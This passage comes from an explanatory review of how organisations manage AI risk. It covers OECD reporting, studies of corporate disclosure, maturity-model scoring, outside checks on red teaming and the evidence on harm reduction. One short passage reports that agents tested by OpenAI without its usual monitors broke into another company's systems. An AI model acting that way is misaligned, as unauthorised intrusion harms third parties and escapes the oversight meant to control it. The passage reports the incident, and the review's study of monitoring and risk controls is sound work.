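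Companies told the OECD that they weren't sure whether to describe the whole organisation or a particular AI system, which made their reports hard to compare. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of specific models, and one concentrated on a model. A customer choosing between two suppliers might therefore find a test procedure from one and a corporate policy from the other, and learn little about which product is safer.

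Most reports also did not separate what an organisation was already doing from what it was planning or trying out. Organisations described red teaming but rarely gave error rates or other results. Bogen and colleagues blame this partly on the questions, many of which asked whether an organisation did something but not how.

The OECD revised the questions in 2026, adding tick-boxes beside the written answers and a simpler format for small firms. Its *Inside AI risk management*, published in November, draws on 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September using the revised questions. The reports cover seven themes, including risk identification, security, governance and the labelling of AI-generated content.

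The most useful results for comparing models with products concern AI agents. Russo and Choi (2026), in *Governing agentic AI*, found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Twenty of the 26 reported specific ways of identifying the risks agents create, and 16 explained how they manage agents through the lifecycle. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the agent's tools, memory, data and connections to other software. One of the eight, a firm with fewer than ten staff, checks each tool for "what it could do without human action". Some of the other 18 may also assess the whole system without having reported it. But the revised form asks about agents directly, so an omission is stronger evidence that an organisation doesn't do this than it would have been in 2025.

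These organisations all volunteered, so they are probably more interested in risk management than most. According to the OECD, more than 50 had pledged to report, so the 31 that did may be the better-prepared ones, although the rest can still submit. The OECD holds each organisation responsible for the accuracy of its own report and doesn't certify that anyone follows the code. Participants in the first round strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, because a company that admitted a weakness might rank below one that hid it. Their concern is reasonable, but without ranking or checking, it can be hard to tell a careless company from a careful one.

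### What the largest companies disclose

To avoid relying on companies that volunteered, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, selected the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. They searched 539 public documents for mentions of 24 AI risks. A language model classified the passages, and people checked every result.

Of the 100 largest companies, 32 didn't acknowledge any AI risks. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62% didn't, plus or minus about eight percentage points. Companies mentioned discrimination most often, followed by weapons and cyberattacks, then fraud.

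Saeri and colleagues compared these results with the views of 272 experts and found no relationship between how severe the experts thought a risk was and how often companies mentioned it. Companies were also no more likely to mention the risks that experts thought companies were most responsible for. Among the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged that an AI system might act against its developers' or users' goals.

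Seventy-one of the 100 largest companies reported at least one measure to reduce AI risk. Only 68 acknowledged any of the 24 risks in the study, so at least three reported a measure without acknowledging any of those risks. The researchers wanted to match each measure to a risk, but companies seldom gave enough detail.

A company may manage a risk well without mentioning it, so these figures don't show how many companies neglect their risks. Saeri and colleagues invited 173 companies to correct mistakes or add documents, and only 16 replied. The sample also left out several leading AI developers because they weren't listed on a stock exchange in December 2025. Even so, an investor usually couldn't tell from what one of these companies had published whether it was managing its main AI risks.

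### From written policy to daily work

In February and March 2024, Reuel, Connolly and colleagues surveyed executives at 1,000 large organisations around the world for *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024). They scored each organisation on organisational maturity (its policies, training and leadership) and operational maturity (the controls working in its AI systems).

Nine per cent of the companies reached the top grade for organisational maturity, but only 0.8% did for operational maturity, and none did for both. About half had a team from several disciplines working on responsible AI, and a quarter had a senior executive dedicated to it. Yet 7% had no control fully in place for the risks they had identified. The researchers concluded that companies were better at planning than at carrying out their plans.

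This is probably right, but the scoring exaggerates the gap. A half-developed policy could earn 50 points out of 100 while a half-installed control earned none, so a company that had half-finished everything would score 50 for organisation and zero for operation.

The survey's questions about controls also covered only the risks that a company had itself identified. A company that identified two risks and fully controlled both could score 100, while one that identified eight and fully controlled four could score 50, despite having dealt with twice as many. This may partly explain why Reuel and colleagues found that companies that identified more risks tended to have lower operational scores.

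The answers came from senior executives, who had some reason to present their companies favourably. The survey excluded companies with annual revenue below about $500 million, and it is best read as a record of early 2024, before AI agents were common. Saeri and colleagues did the most comparable recent study, but they examined documents instead of surveying people, so we can't tell whether practice has improved by comparing the two sets of figures.

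*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, is a better source on how practice has changed over time. Before 2023, these people often described improvised work. Some developers discovered bias by chance or discussed fairness informally. More recent studies describe specialist jobs, regular fairness tests and databases of failures that users have reported. Some companies count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

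Some organisations still have trouble putting their risk management requirements into practice. Studies in finance, recruitment and health care found companies that formally required fairness tests but rarely assigned anyone with the skills to run them. An outsider who saw only the written requirement would assume these companies run the tests. Elsewhere, staff struggled to keep documents up to date as models changed, or didn't know whose job it was.

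Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 used interviews, which show more of daily work than annual reports do. But people may describe their work as tidier than it is, and only three studies observed them at work. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, and the studies come mostly from the US and Europe. The review also stops in August 2025, so it covers little of the recent spread of agents.

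Frontier AI companies have gaps even in their written plans. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the median score for risk governance across twelve companies' frameworks was 20%, and seven scored zero for internal audit.

### How a maturity model scores an organisation

A maturity model is a scale for judging how developed an organisation's practices are. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) presents one based on NIST's four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage). The model was a response to a gap between what companies claimed and what they reported doing. In 2022, 76% of large companies claimed some form of commitment to AI ethics, but only 9% reported documenting their data and models, and 2% reported keeping a log of incidents. Reuel and colleagues later found a similar gap.

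The evaluator works through up to 60 statements about specific actions, such as regularly checking a product for bias and recording the results. Some statements apply only after a product reaches a certain stage, so a team still designing a product doesn't lose marks for having no monitoring.

For each statement, the evaluator judges three things as low, medium or high:

- how much of NIST's advice the activity covers
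- how robust it is, for example whether trained people do it regularly with enough money and time
- how widely the organisation consults people inside and outside it

Three highs give a score of 5, three mediums a 3 and three lows a 1. The evaluator must give evidence for each score. An organisation with several products can score each one and combine the results, or it can score itself as a whole, which is quicker.

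Suppose the pharmacy chain scores its three AI tools and takes simple averages. It sets policy centrally, so it scores Govern once for the whole company.

| | Map | Measure | Manage | Govern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock forecasting | 5 | 5 | 5 | |
| Medicines assistant | 4 | 4 | 4 | |
| Applicant screening | 3 | 1 | 2 | |
| Whole company | 4 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 5 |

The bottom row averages 4 out of 5, and the chain could publish that figure in its annual report. But the chain hardly tests the screening tool, and excellent stock forecasts don't help an applicant whom the tool wrongly rejects. The average also gives each tool the same weight, however many people it affects.

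Dotan and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. They suggest reporting a separate score for each function, because a high score for Govern and low scores for the others may mean that a company has policies it doesn't follow. They also suggest separate scores for subjects such as privacy and fairness. Neither breakdown would necessarily reveal one badly managed product among forty. To reveal it, the company needs to publish its lowest product score as well as its average.

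Two evaluators may give the same company different scores. Dotan and colleagues accept this and treat the score as a structured opinion, which makes it better suited to finding weaknesses within a company than to ranking companies.

### What an outsider can check

The Berkeley team tested the guidance in its profile for general-purpose models on GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, which companies had already released. The team rated how far each developer had fulfilled each step, as it explained in Tech Policy Press' *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* It wanted to find out whether the guidance would work in practice, not to check compliance, since the developers hadn't agreed to follow it.

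Anyone who repeats this exercise from outside a company will find some steps much easier to rate than others.

| Recommended step | What an outsider can check | What only the company knows |
|---|---|---|
| Tell customers and the public about risks | Whether a system card exists and which risks it covers | Which findings the company left out |
| Red-team the model | How the released model responds to known attacks | What the testers found first, and who acted on it |
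| Increase the model's size in steps | Very little | Results from the smaller versions, and what would have stopped the work |
| Use independent auditors | Who they were and what they published | What they asked for and didn't receive |
| Set risk thresholds before each major decision | Any thresholds the company published | Whether managers seriously considered stopping |

Outsiders can most easily verify a step that ends in a public document, so ratings based on public evidence tend to favour companies that publish a lot. A low rating may mean that the company skipped the step or that it did the work and kept it private, and outsiders often can't tell which.

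Researchers can answer only some of these questions with access to the model. Meta published the weights of Llama 2, so researchers could test it without Meta's permission and more freely than the other three models. But they couldn't learn from the weights who approved the release or what evidence the approvers had seen.

Outsiders know least about how AI companies use their own models internally. In June 2026, none of OpenAI's published safety documents disclosed that the company was testing models without its usual monitors. This became public because the agents being tested broke into another company's systems.

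### What is reasonable for a small organisation?

Layered procedures cost a small firm proportionately more. If Larkfield employed one risk specialist and one internal auditor, they would make up about 3% of its 60 staff, the same share as 200 people at a company of 6,000. A firm of eight can't have three lines of defence, because the person who builds the product may also sell it and answer complaints.

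Small firms also find it harder to get information. Bogen and colleagues found that specialist application makers often knew little about their suppliers' models and so struggled to answer questions about training data. Some lacked the staff or the policy knowledge to complete a report.

A small firm may manage risk better than its paperwork suggests. Dotan and colleagues heard from a start-up that feared a low score because it had never turned its working practices into formal policies. They point out that large companies often write a policy first and put it into practice later, while small ones may start with the practice. Their model allows for both, but many others are designed as though every company writes the policy first.

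Small firms aren't necessarily careful, and some used their Hiroshima reports partly as advertising. There is also little research on how careful they are, because Reuel and colleagues excluded smaller companies, Saeri and colleagues studied only very large ones, and just three of the 24 organisations in Bogen and colleagues' review had fewer than ten staff.

#### The UK government's toolkit for project teams

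The UK government's September 2026 toolkit shows how a project team might manage risk without setting up new departments. It is for the public sector, but a firm like Larkfield could adapt it. It contains a guide, a list of questions for finding risks, a workbook for recording them and a dashboard. A team that already has a suitable risk register can use that instead of the workbook.

The toolkit lists eight roles, from governance officer to end user, and allows one person to hold several. At Larkfield, the head of quality might serve as governance officer and handle compliance, with a lawyer on call for difficult questions. If she had helped build a product, another team's manager or an outside tester could check it.

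Under the toolkit, the organisation, rather than the project team, should set the risk appetite, and in a government department the board should approve it. Teams then compare their own risks with that appetite, and reassess those risks after events such as a trial release or a change of model.

The team scores a risk by rating its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. This is quick, but it handles rare disasters badly. A catastrophe with a likelihood of 1 scores 5, the same as a trivial problem that is almost certain. The lowest likelihood band includes everything below 5%, so a one-in-25 risk gets the same rating as a one-in-4,000 risk. Teams can give some risks more weight, but it would be safer to list every potentially catastrophic risk separately, whatever its score.

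#### Does procedure become box-ticking?

Many people who work on responsible AI worry that documentation is turning into a compliance exercise that nobody uses to think about the product, a concern Deng and colleagues report. Bogen and colleagues warn that readers, and even the companies themselves, may come to see the Hiroshima reports as public relations. A company can also raise its maturity score by improving its records without improving its products.

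Defenders of procedure can point to some benefits. Several organisations told the OECD that preparing a Hiroshima report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between engineers, lawyers and executives. Dotan and colleagues argue that dropping process scores wouldn't prevent manipulation, because companies can also manipulate direct measures of harm. They add, correctly, that a voluntary scheme puts less pressure on companies to cheat. It also puts less pressure on them to improve.

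Both sides could be right about different procedures. A better way to judge a procedure is by whether it ever changes a decision. For example, Larkfield's rule on sharing successful attacks led the head of quality to suspend the tool that summarised case files. If a monthly risk meeting has never delayed a release, changed a product or led to a new test, a small firm should probably drop it and use the time for testing.

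### Does any of this reduce harm?

None of the reports, surveys and reviews above measures whether AI risk management reduces harm. They record what organisations publish, what executives and staff say, and which activities take place. Only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included controlled experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, also describes as limited the evidence on how effective risk management is in the real world.

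The evidence for individual controls is better. OpenAI's tests of its monitors after the Hugging Face incident, and Vaid's experiments with warnings among agents, make it plausible that organisations using such controls will do less damage. But these results come from tests, and a control helps only if the company switches it on. Nobody has measured whether boards, audits and decision gates make companies more likely to use their controls.

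Severe failures are too rare for a simple comparison of companies to show whether risk management reduces them. Suppose good risk management halves a company's yearly chance of a severe failure from 1% to 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to follow about 4,700 companies with good risk management and 4,700 without it for a year.

Counts of reported incidents can also mislead, because a company that starts looking for failures will find more of them. Companies that choose to manage risk carefully probably differ from the rest in other ways, such as having more money or more cautious customers.

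Researchers have overcome some of these problems in other fields. Saeri and colleagues cite a study of a UK rule that made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers found that those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar European companies. They could make this comparison because the rule applied to only one group and both measured emissions in tonnes. AI harms have no common unit, but a company could choose one for its own products.

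The software company with forty products could do this for ordinary mistakes by introducing independent testing for twenty products chosen at random, and for the rest six months later. Reviewers who didn't know which group a product was in would check samples of real conversations from both groups. If one conversation in 1,000 normally contained a harmful error, they would need at least 47,000 conversations from each group to have a good chance of detecting a halving of that rate, and more if the products differed greatly. Software could do a first pass. The company would learn whether independent testing was worth the money for everyday errors, but not whether it prevented catastrophes.
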